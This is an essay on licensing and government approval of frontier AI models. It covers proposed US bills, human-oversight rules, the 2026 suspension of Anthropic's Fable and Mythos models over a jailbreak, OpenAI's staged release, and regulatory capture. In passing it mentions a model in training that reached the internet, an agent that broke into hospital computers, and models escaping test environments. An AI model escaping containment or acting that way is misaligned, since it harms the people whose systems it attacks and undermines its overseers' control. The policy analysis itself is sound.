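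In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed that individual engineers should need a license to build commercial AI products, as doctors do to treat patients. The profession would write its own technical standards and discipline members who ignored them, and courts could use the standards to judge malpractice. She aimed to shift control over design from companies to engineers who owe a duty to the public.

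Licensing individual engineers addresses the argument about profit more directly than most other forms of licensing. The engineers who advised against launching *Challenger* understood the danger, but their managers could overrule them. That would have been much harder if the launch had needed an engineer's signature and signing recklessly would have ended that engineer's career. AI engineers already have some bargaining power. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave. A license they could lose would give engineers a reason to use that power for safety.

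However, it is hard to say whose signature should count, because an AI engineer may work on a small part of the training data and never see the test results, whereas a surgeon is responsible for a particular patient. Courts can also use medicine's long record of which treatments work to judge what a competent doctor would have done. AI engineers have no such record for controlling systems more capable than themselves, so an early professional standard might amount to doing what other developers do.

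In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. They would choose which companies to regulate by a measure such as spending on AI research. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models. A company also couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models.

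They didn't propose licensing these companies, but a license requirement is easier to add to a rule about companies than to one about models. Bank regulators can refuse to let unsuitable people run a bank, and can require its owners to put in enough of their own money to absorb losses. An AI authority could similarly reject a company with poor security or no one who can stop a launch. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and might do so sooner than a badly run one.

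### One developer's license

The five kinds of license can work together. Imagine a developer called Juniper in a country that requires permission at each stage.

1. *The company.* Juniper names the people who can stop its work and lets inspectors try to steal an old model. They succeed in two days. The authority grants the license three months later, once Juniper has fixed the weakness.
2. *The training run.* Juniper plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $420 million at the prices used earlier. The authority allows it on condition that Juniper stops to test the model at two points. At the second, the model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, so Juniper has to finish the run on computers with no internet connection.
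3. *Internal use.* Juniper wants 2,000 employees to use the model. The authority allows 200 for the first month and plants 20 errors in the work they check. They catch 11. Juniper has to give each person fewer agents to supervise before anyone else may join.
4. *The release.* After a 60-day review, the authority lets customers use the model on Juniper's servers. It refuses permission to publish the weights, because it could never reverse that decision. Juniper appeals and loses.
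5. *Changes.* Juniper reports small updates afterwards. It needs new approval for any update that makes the model much better at something dangerous.
6. *Withdrawal.* Eight months later, a customer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Juniper knew within hours but took nine days to report it, although the license allowed one. The authority suspends the release and, when it finds two earlier incidents that Juniper hid, withdraws the company's license.

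If the model would have earned $10 million a day, the 60-day review costs Juniper $600 million, more than it spent on the training run. Juniper will press for a quick answer, and will probably complain that a rival got one sooner. But its rivals need the same review, so Juniper doesn't lose the race by waiting, as it might if it had chosen to wait on its own.

Appeals over licenses need someone qualified to hear them. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a licensing bill that gave judges a role. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* preferred that approval be decided on technical grounds, with judges intervening only to ensure the process was fair. This division is sensible because a judge can tell whether officials ignored evidence without knowing how to test a model.

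Withdrawal is likely to be the hardest step. By then, hospitals and payroll departments may depend on Juniper's model, so switching it off could also harm people. If the authority's only penalty is closing the company, it will often do nothing. Fines, limits on new customers and bans on particular uses would make its threats more believable. The authority also needs control over the copy on Juniper's own computers, because a model that is too dangerous for customers may be just as dangerous in the laboratory.

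### Three bills in Congress

Three bills from late 2026 would give the US government very different amounts of control over developers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The first two columns of the table are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the third is based on the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar).

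| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, with tests before internal use and before release | Advanced development pauses until an agency has rules and a review process; superintelligence stays banned |
| Who examines | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | A new cabinet-level agency |
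| Who can refuse | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The agency, but it couldn't permit superintelligence |
| Consequences for the developer | The government can block the model | A blocked release, civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | A "corporate death penalty", and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a license. Schiff had already argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and shouldn't repeat the mistake, and that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. Hashim and colleagues think the act would formalize what the Trump administration already does when it holds back models. Under the act, a developer would at least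 know the rules beforehand.

A license for release has a large gap because it doesn't cover models that stay inside the company. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September after a model in training had reached the internet, long before release was under consideration. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for examination before both internal and external use. SAFE would provide for this, but MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would not.

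SAFE also lets the government do the testing itself, while MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act rely on private organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar plan in June, said that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster than building a private profession from nothing, and more independent. This seems right while there are so few developers. Government testing avoids the problem of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories they measured.

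The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. In Gan's race model, the whole takeoff period lasts 18 months or less. Nobody knows whether AI will advance that fast, but a bill meant to address that possibility should probably take effect sooner.

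*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the third bill on September 3. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the sponsors unveiled it on September 23. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would have no conditions for lifting it, unlike the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would end if scientists and the public were satisfied. The sponsors point out that the prison sentence resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

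The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the Statement on Superintelligence, which concerns only AI that far outperforms everyone. The bill's summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. If it means an average person, the frontier models of late 2026 arguably qualify already, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors may intend this. If they don't, a court could have to interpret the word "broad" to decide which products are legal.

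A second part of the definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to test. An examiner can't let a system attempt it, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would have a strong reason not to look for evidence that its system is capable of it.

### Making developers keep people involved

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which today can test models only by agreement, require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

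A license that required human checking would fit the argument about profit well. Every developer in the country would have to pay for it, just as every airline has to pay for a second pilot, so none would be at a disadvantage to the others.

Much depends on how the center would specify a level. A rule would work better if it measured whether the people involved can do their job. For instance, it could limit how many agents one person supervises, require staff to catch 80 percent of planted errors, or reserve certain decisions, such as starting a large training run, for a named person who has had a week to review the evidence. A rule that people must approve half of all experiments would be weaker, because they could easily approve them without reading. A developer's own estimate of how much of its research is led by AI wouldn't be a good basis either.

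Several countries already require human oversight by law, but mostly where businesses and public bodies use AI to make decisions about people.

- *The European Union.* The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the habit of trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.
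- *Vietnam.* The country's AI law took effect in March 2026. One of its basic principles is that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene in what they decide and do.
- *South Korea.* The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and lending. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

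The European list comes close to meeting the four conditions for human judgment. It covers understanding and the power to refuse, but doesn't explicitly give the overseer enough time. Vietnam's principle is the broadest and therefore the hardest to enforce, because someone able to intervene in millions of decisions will do so in very few. South Korea's fine would do little to deter a company that saves one employee's salary by leaving out human supervision.

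None of these oversight rules was written mainly for an AI developer that lets agents design its next model. A European company that uses AI to reject job applicants must have someone who can overrule the AI, but the rule doesn't require anyone to watch an agent running experiments in a laboratory. SAFE would extend oversight to such agents.

SAFE would also let the center make developers state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building models. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure than capabilities, but are an imperfect substitute. Suppose the limit lets a developer double its computing power in a year, and better methods make each operation three times as useful. The developer can then build a model that would have needed six times its original computing power with the old methods. A limit on capabilities avoids this, but the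 developer may not learn that it has broken the limit until after it has trained the model. The authority would then have to keep the model locked up, or make the developer use a weaker version.

A waiting period is simpler. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. He argues that the danger depends on how people build AI and whether someone makes them hold a model back, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic hadn't committed to slowing down alone in September, but it has now slowed down slightly.

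If a developer finishes a model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens each cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers and older models keep working in the meantime. An inspector only has to check a date, which is much easier than measuring capabilities. The wait also gives people time to study a model before they rely on it, but it doesn't ensure that they use the time well or limit how much more capable the next model may be.

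Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go further, banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Deciding where self-improvement starts is difficult. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, so a strict reading would ban the way they work today, while a loose one might allow everything except a laboratory that runs without people.

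### Objections to licensing

An agency could review every major AI model before release with about 100 people. This assumes that five developers each release a major model every two months, which makes 30 reviews a year, and that 20 people work on each review for two months. At $500,000 each, the reviewers would cost $50 million a year, a small fraction of what the developers spend. Critics say that licensing is infeasible because no agency has the staff or the knowledge, and the Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a required review constrains developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up. Finding 100 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer would be harder than paying them.

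There is no standard a model can meet to show that it is safe, and more money won't produce one, so the objection is right about any license that promises safety. It is much weaker against a license that checks for known precautions. Critics who say nobody can tell whether a frontier model is safe must also accept that its developer can't tell, which is hardly a reason to let the developer proceed.

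Licensing could also shut out small developers. A $5 million application adds less than 4 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run, but doubles the cost of a $5 million project. A threshold based on spending or compute would exempt the smaller project. But each time the authority lowers the threshold to keep up with better methods, it subjects developers to licensing who are less able to afford the paperwork. Large companies may welcome this, and it is one way they could turn licensing to their advantage.

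Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because an authority that can't take a release back has good reason to refuse it. Researchers, small businesses and poorer countries would then lose models that they can run and adapt without asking an American company. As a compromise, the authority could let developers publish a model's weights after it has run on their own servers for, say, a year without serious trouble. This trial would reveal some dangers, but not those that appear only when someone removes the safeguards. The authority would have to test for those separately by retraining a copy of the model to misbehave.

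Work might also move abroad. If American developers need a license and others don't, the most ambitious researchers could go elsewhere, and the United States would lose both the industry and its influence over it. A government can reduce this risk by requiring a license to sell a model in its market, rather than to train one there. Foreign carmakers follow American safety rules so they can sell cars in America, and a frontier developer similarly needs many rich customers to pay for its chips. Most of those chips come from a few suppliers in countries allied with the United States.

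This works less well for open weights, because anyone can download them without the developer selling anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, is Chinese, and no American license could have kept it off the internet. But the leading open models are some months behind the frontier, so a license at the frontier could give people with access to the newest models those months to prepare for what everyone will soon have, for example by repairing the security flaws the models find.

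In the United States, courts might find that some AI licenses restrict speech. The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to require permission to publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to put encryption software online. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and the rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the question remained open.

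Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn how a model works by reading hundreds of billions of numbers the way a programmer can read Bernstein's code. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but that the government could still restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. None of these decisions settles how the Supreme Court would treat a license for AI.

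The objection is strongest against requiring a license to publish weights, especially if officials could refuse a model because of its political answers. It is much weaker against rules on securing data centers or supervising agents that act on other people's computers. Licensing engineers can also restrict speech. Oregon's engineering board once fined a man $500 after he criticized the timing of traffic lights and called himself an engineer without a license. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that he was free to do both. A licensing system for AI engineers would have to leave unlicensed people free to study models and publish what they find.

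Courts have sometimes accepted a requirement to get permission before publishing, if the procedure is strict enough. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI authority with a 60-day deadline and published technical criteria would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that could leave an application unanswered. But the authority would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish, whereas most supporters of licensing want the developer to prove that it is safe.

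## Governments with the power to refuse, and how it can be misused

An authority with the power to refuse dangerous models can also misuse it to block a safe one, perhaps to punish a company that has annoyed the president or to help that company's rival. It can also approve a dangerous model for equally bad reasons. In the summer of 2026 the US government began to decide when the public could use particular models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. This provides some evidence of how the power works without written rules.

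### An order that disclaimed licensing

The Trump administration scrapped the first draft of its order on AI security in May 2026, after weeks of argument inside the White House. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials asked for 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

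President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It directs the security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

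The order also states that nothing in this section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore doesn't create a power to license models, but it also doesn't take away any powers that other laws had already given agencies.

Even the voluntary part pressures developers to join. As Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Participants also help choose who gets early access, which is worth money. Reddy considers that developers might instead ignore the framework because nothing happens to those who stay out, but this became much less likely ten days after the order.

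### Anthropic's models go offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the department feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

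The government didn't publish the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the letter most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. So Anthropic literally needed a license, although the president's order had disclaimed licensing.

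The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say the jailbreak opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos and that Anthropic didn't take their concerns seriously. A source close to the company says officials gave no details in their first call and just asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

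According to Anthropic, the jailbreak got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide staff and computing power for government research.

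### OpenAI's limited preview

When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

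OpenAI agreed and started the limited preview on June 26. It sent customers' names to officials, who responded. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its participation voluntary but didn't want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the model hadn't reached the critical level for hacking that its successor, Astra, reached in August.

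The Commerce Department's testing center examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model launched publicly on July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). If those changes made the model safer, the public benefited from the 13-day wait.

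Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported in July that the government had cleared the model, also quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This may be true in law, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

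### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by August 1 and went through it with invited companies three days later, but decided not to publish it. The June order had classified the hacking test but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to see. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October.

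Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on those meetings, says the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

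Limiting employees' access is a good idea that many proposals lack. Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds because it exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. People could at least have learned from a review what to prepare for.

### Whether the government was right

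The case for the June order starts with how little officials knew that Friday. If there was a 1 percent chance that the jailbreak would let criminals use Mythos's full abilities and do $100 billion in damage before anyone stopped them, the expected loss was $1 billion, probably more than it costs to switch off two models for a weekend. Unlike the attacks, the order could be reversed if officials were wrong. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is mostly fierce criticism of the administration, but it accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

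This case grew weaker the longer the order lasted. Switching off Fable prevents only the attacks that criminals couldn't carry out with another model. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak gave criminals nothing new, and an order meant to keep a technique from Chinese spies made little sense when a Chinese model could already perform it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had made the same point publicly on June 12. Government experts could have checked it within days by giving the other models the same tasks, yet the controls lasted 18 days.

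Anthropic's second argument, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), is that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today. The government never said what standard it had applied, and its reason may have been much better or much worse than the one Anthropic heard.

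Some people suspected the worse explanation, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of its models. Two weeks later, officials also held back OpenAI, with which they had no similar dispute, and this is some evidence against that suspicion. However, OpenAI received a request and had a limited launch, while Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had shown officials its plans and hadn't yet released the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

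On the public evidence, a short emergency suspension was defensible, but more than two weeks without a published reason was not. The GPT-5.6 preview is easier to defend because the delay came before launch and some customers could use the model. But the preview also gave officials a say over which companies got a powerful tool first. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly makes one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without a published list of who had access.

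### Approval in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of any chatbot, image generator or similar AI service that could influence public opinion, and to register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering it to the public. In practice registration works as a license, because officials test the model themselves and can reject it. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

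Under a technical standard from 2024, reviewers sample at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination and invasion of privacy.

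China can set a pass mark for its AI services because its test mostly covers what a model says, and a government can decide which answers it dislikes. Nobody has a pass mark for the safety of a general-purpose model, and China's test would reveal little about whether a model can hack into a power station. China's rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they leave the same gap as an American license that covered only release.

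China's system is weak evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must ruin an industry, since Moonshot and Alibaba have stayed within months of the frontier under it. It also warns against relying too heavily on transparency. China has published more about its pass mark than the United States has about its August framework, yet China's published rules require political censorship. Publishing the criteria helps people see an abuse, but they also need courts or elections that can end it.

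### Regulatory capture in both directions

A government can misuse its power for its own purposes, or for those of the companies it is supposed to control. The second kind of misuse is called regulatory capture. The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can profit from it. Suppose a rule brings six companies $100 million each and costs 300 million customers $2 each. The total gain equals the total cost, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists, while few customers would write a letter over $2.

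American aviation has seen two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. From 1950 to 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline, received 79 applications to start a major scheduled airline and granted none, protecting existing airlines from new competition. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, was later too permissive. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

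When AI companies ask for regulation, they may want rules strict enough to keep others out or weak enough not to burden themselves. The August framework could partly serve both aims. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings, so the largest developers could prepare for rules that others hadn't read. Small companies also fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. But the exemption for open models spares many of these companies a 30-day delay, which helps them catch up. The secrecy gave the briefed companies an advantage, but the framework does little to keep out new rivals.

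### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

Both developers have described in writing the laws they want, which makes it easier to test the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on the same day as the June order. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that Politico published in October.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | A federal testing center, with certified private assessors for periodic checks | Private evaluators, who certify themselves |
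| Who can block a release | Nobody | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what grounds | None | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

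The deadline gives developers a reason to want a slow evaluator. If a review takes 45 days and the law allows 30, the model is released before testing is finished, so a company can benefit from lobbying against a bigger budget for the testing center. But if no model could be released until its review ended, officials could block one by doing nothing. A fairer rule might allow release after the deadline unless officials can persuade a judge that they need another two weeks.

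OpenAI defends its proposal by arguing that elected governments should set the rules, and that they first need an institution that understands the technology. The proposal would also keep developers liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology credits OpenAI with offering a full framework, but worries that Congress might cancel the state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving developers subject to neither. It also says the required reviews could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier. The burden would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the reviews.

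Anthropic took a much stricter position in June, proposing that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Its October bill still includes a power to block. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require testing, publication, independent evaluation and strong security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

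Other critics were harsher. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists their main complaints:

- The judge would decide every question without deferring to the government or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. The bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving it available.
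- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.
- State legislatures and courts couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

Hashim also finds improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on security, models that escape their test environments, and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

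The word "imminent" may matter more than any of these. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion match those in California's law, but its test is whether a risk is foreseeable and material. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill a million people in the next five years. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent and allow the release. By the time an attack was imminent, the person planning it might already have what they needed from the model.

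Both proposals look more like attempts to limit what a regulator could do to the companies that wrote them than attempts to keep rivals out. Both aim at the most capable models, and neither lets officials turn away a newcomer. The industry's effort to cut the government's review from 90 days to 14 also looks like an attempt to limit the regulator. Anthropic's motive need not be purely commercial, since a company that has lost its best product overnight because of an unexplained letter has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. But it could have asked for protection against arbitrary orders without making well-founded ones so difficult.

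### Safeguards on the power to refuse

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants to give the executive temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Four safeguards recur in such proposals, and some would have made more difference than others in 2026.

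| | The order against Anthropic | The GPT-5.6 preview | The August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic could have tested Fable against them before launch | OpenAI would have known what "Mythos-like" meant | Every developer could see which models it covers |
| Written reasons | Experts could have checked the claim about the jailbreak within days | Little, unless the law treats a request as a decision | Little, until officials use it to hold back a model |
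| Court review | A judge could have asked why other models were still available | None, because OpenAI had agreed | Little, because it is voluntary |
| A 14-day limit on suspensions | The controls would have ended four days sooner, unless officials justified an extension | None, because the preview lasted 13 days | It would shorten the 30-day review only if it covered voluntary delays too |

Published criteria would have helped in all three cases. Officials could publish the standard, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended system without human help, while keeping the test questions secret. A few outsiders with security clearance could confirm that the test measures that standard.

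Court review matters most for the June order, because the 2018 export law exempts such decisions from most of the usual legal challenges to government agencies. Anthropic might still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but it chose to comply and negotiate. Who has to go to court also matters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft under which the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision. Anthropic's bill would require the government to win in court before blocking a model. The Senate draft's approach is better for a fast-moving danger, provided that a judge hears the case within days and the block lapses if the government can't defend it.

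The GPT-5.6 column has the most gaps because an informal request avoids nearly every safeguard. If the company has "agreed", there is no decision to explain or appeal. A law could treat any official request to delay or restrict a model as a formal decision and require the government to publish written reasons within, say, 60 days. Officials would lose some flexibility, and companies might lose some goodwill. But without such a law, an administration that found the formal procedure inconvenient could avoid it by asking the company informally.

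Most of these safeguards protect developers from a government that refuses too much, but the public also needs protection from a government that approves models too readily, whether because a company is a political ally or because officials want to beat China. A developer that is refused will hire lawyers, but nobody has the same incentive to challenge an approval. So the authority should also give written reasons when it approves a model against its experts' advice, and an independent inspector should be able to read the file. The MONITOR Act would at least put these decisions in a civilian agency, through a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs where it can be "seen and questioned", not inside the national security agencies.

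### Doing without a power to refuse

Some people draw the opposite lesson from 2026, that no government should have this power, because a president could abuse it. Adam Thierer, who popularized the idea of permissionless innovation and now works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the administration's approach a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (in Nolan's report). On the free-market view, companies should police themselves, customers should leave the careless ones, and courts should make companies pay for the harm they cause.

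The Fable episode gives this view some support. Amazon, a private company, found the jailbreak, and Anthropic built the new filter. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score close to zero on the first measure. With such a scale in June, officials might have left Fable online.

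But Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, and the filter annoys paying customers by blocking harmless requests, so the company might not have built it so quickly, or at all, without the government's order. The order made the product worse for no benefit if the jailbreak was harmless, but otherwise it protected strangers in a way that the company's customers wouldn't have paid for. Under self-policing, the company with the most to lose from withdrawing the model decides whether the jailbreak is serious.

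Liability can also be hard to prove once records are deleted. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A hospital that discovers a break-in after three months may find that the records linking the attack to the model no longer exist. Longer storage would help the hospital's lawyers but reduce other users' privacy.

The free-market view is weakest for harms too large for any company to pay for. Its supporters also have to account for what happened in June, when the United States government used an export law to take two AI models off the market, even though the country had no licensing law for such models. Officials had the power to refuse, but no duty to explain how they used it. Anyone who wants to abolish that power would have to get Congress to limit the export law as well.
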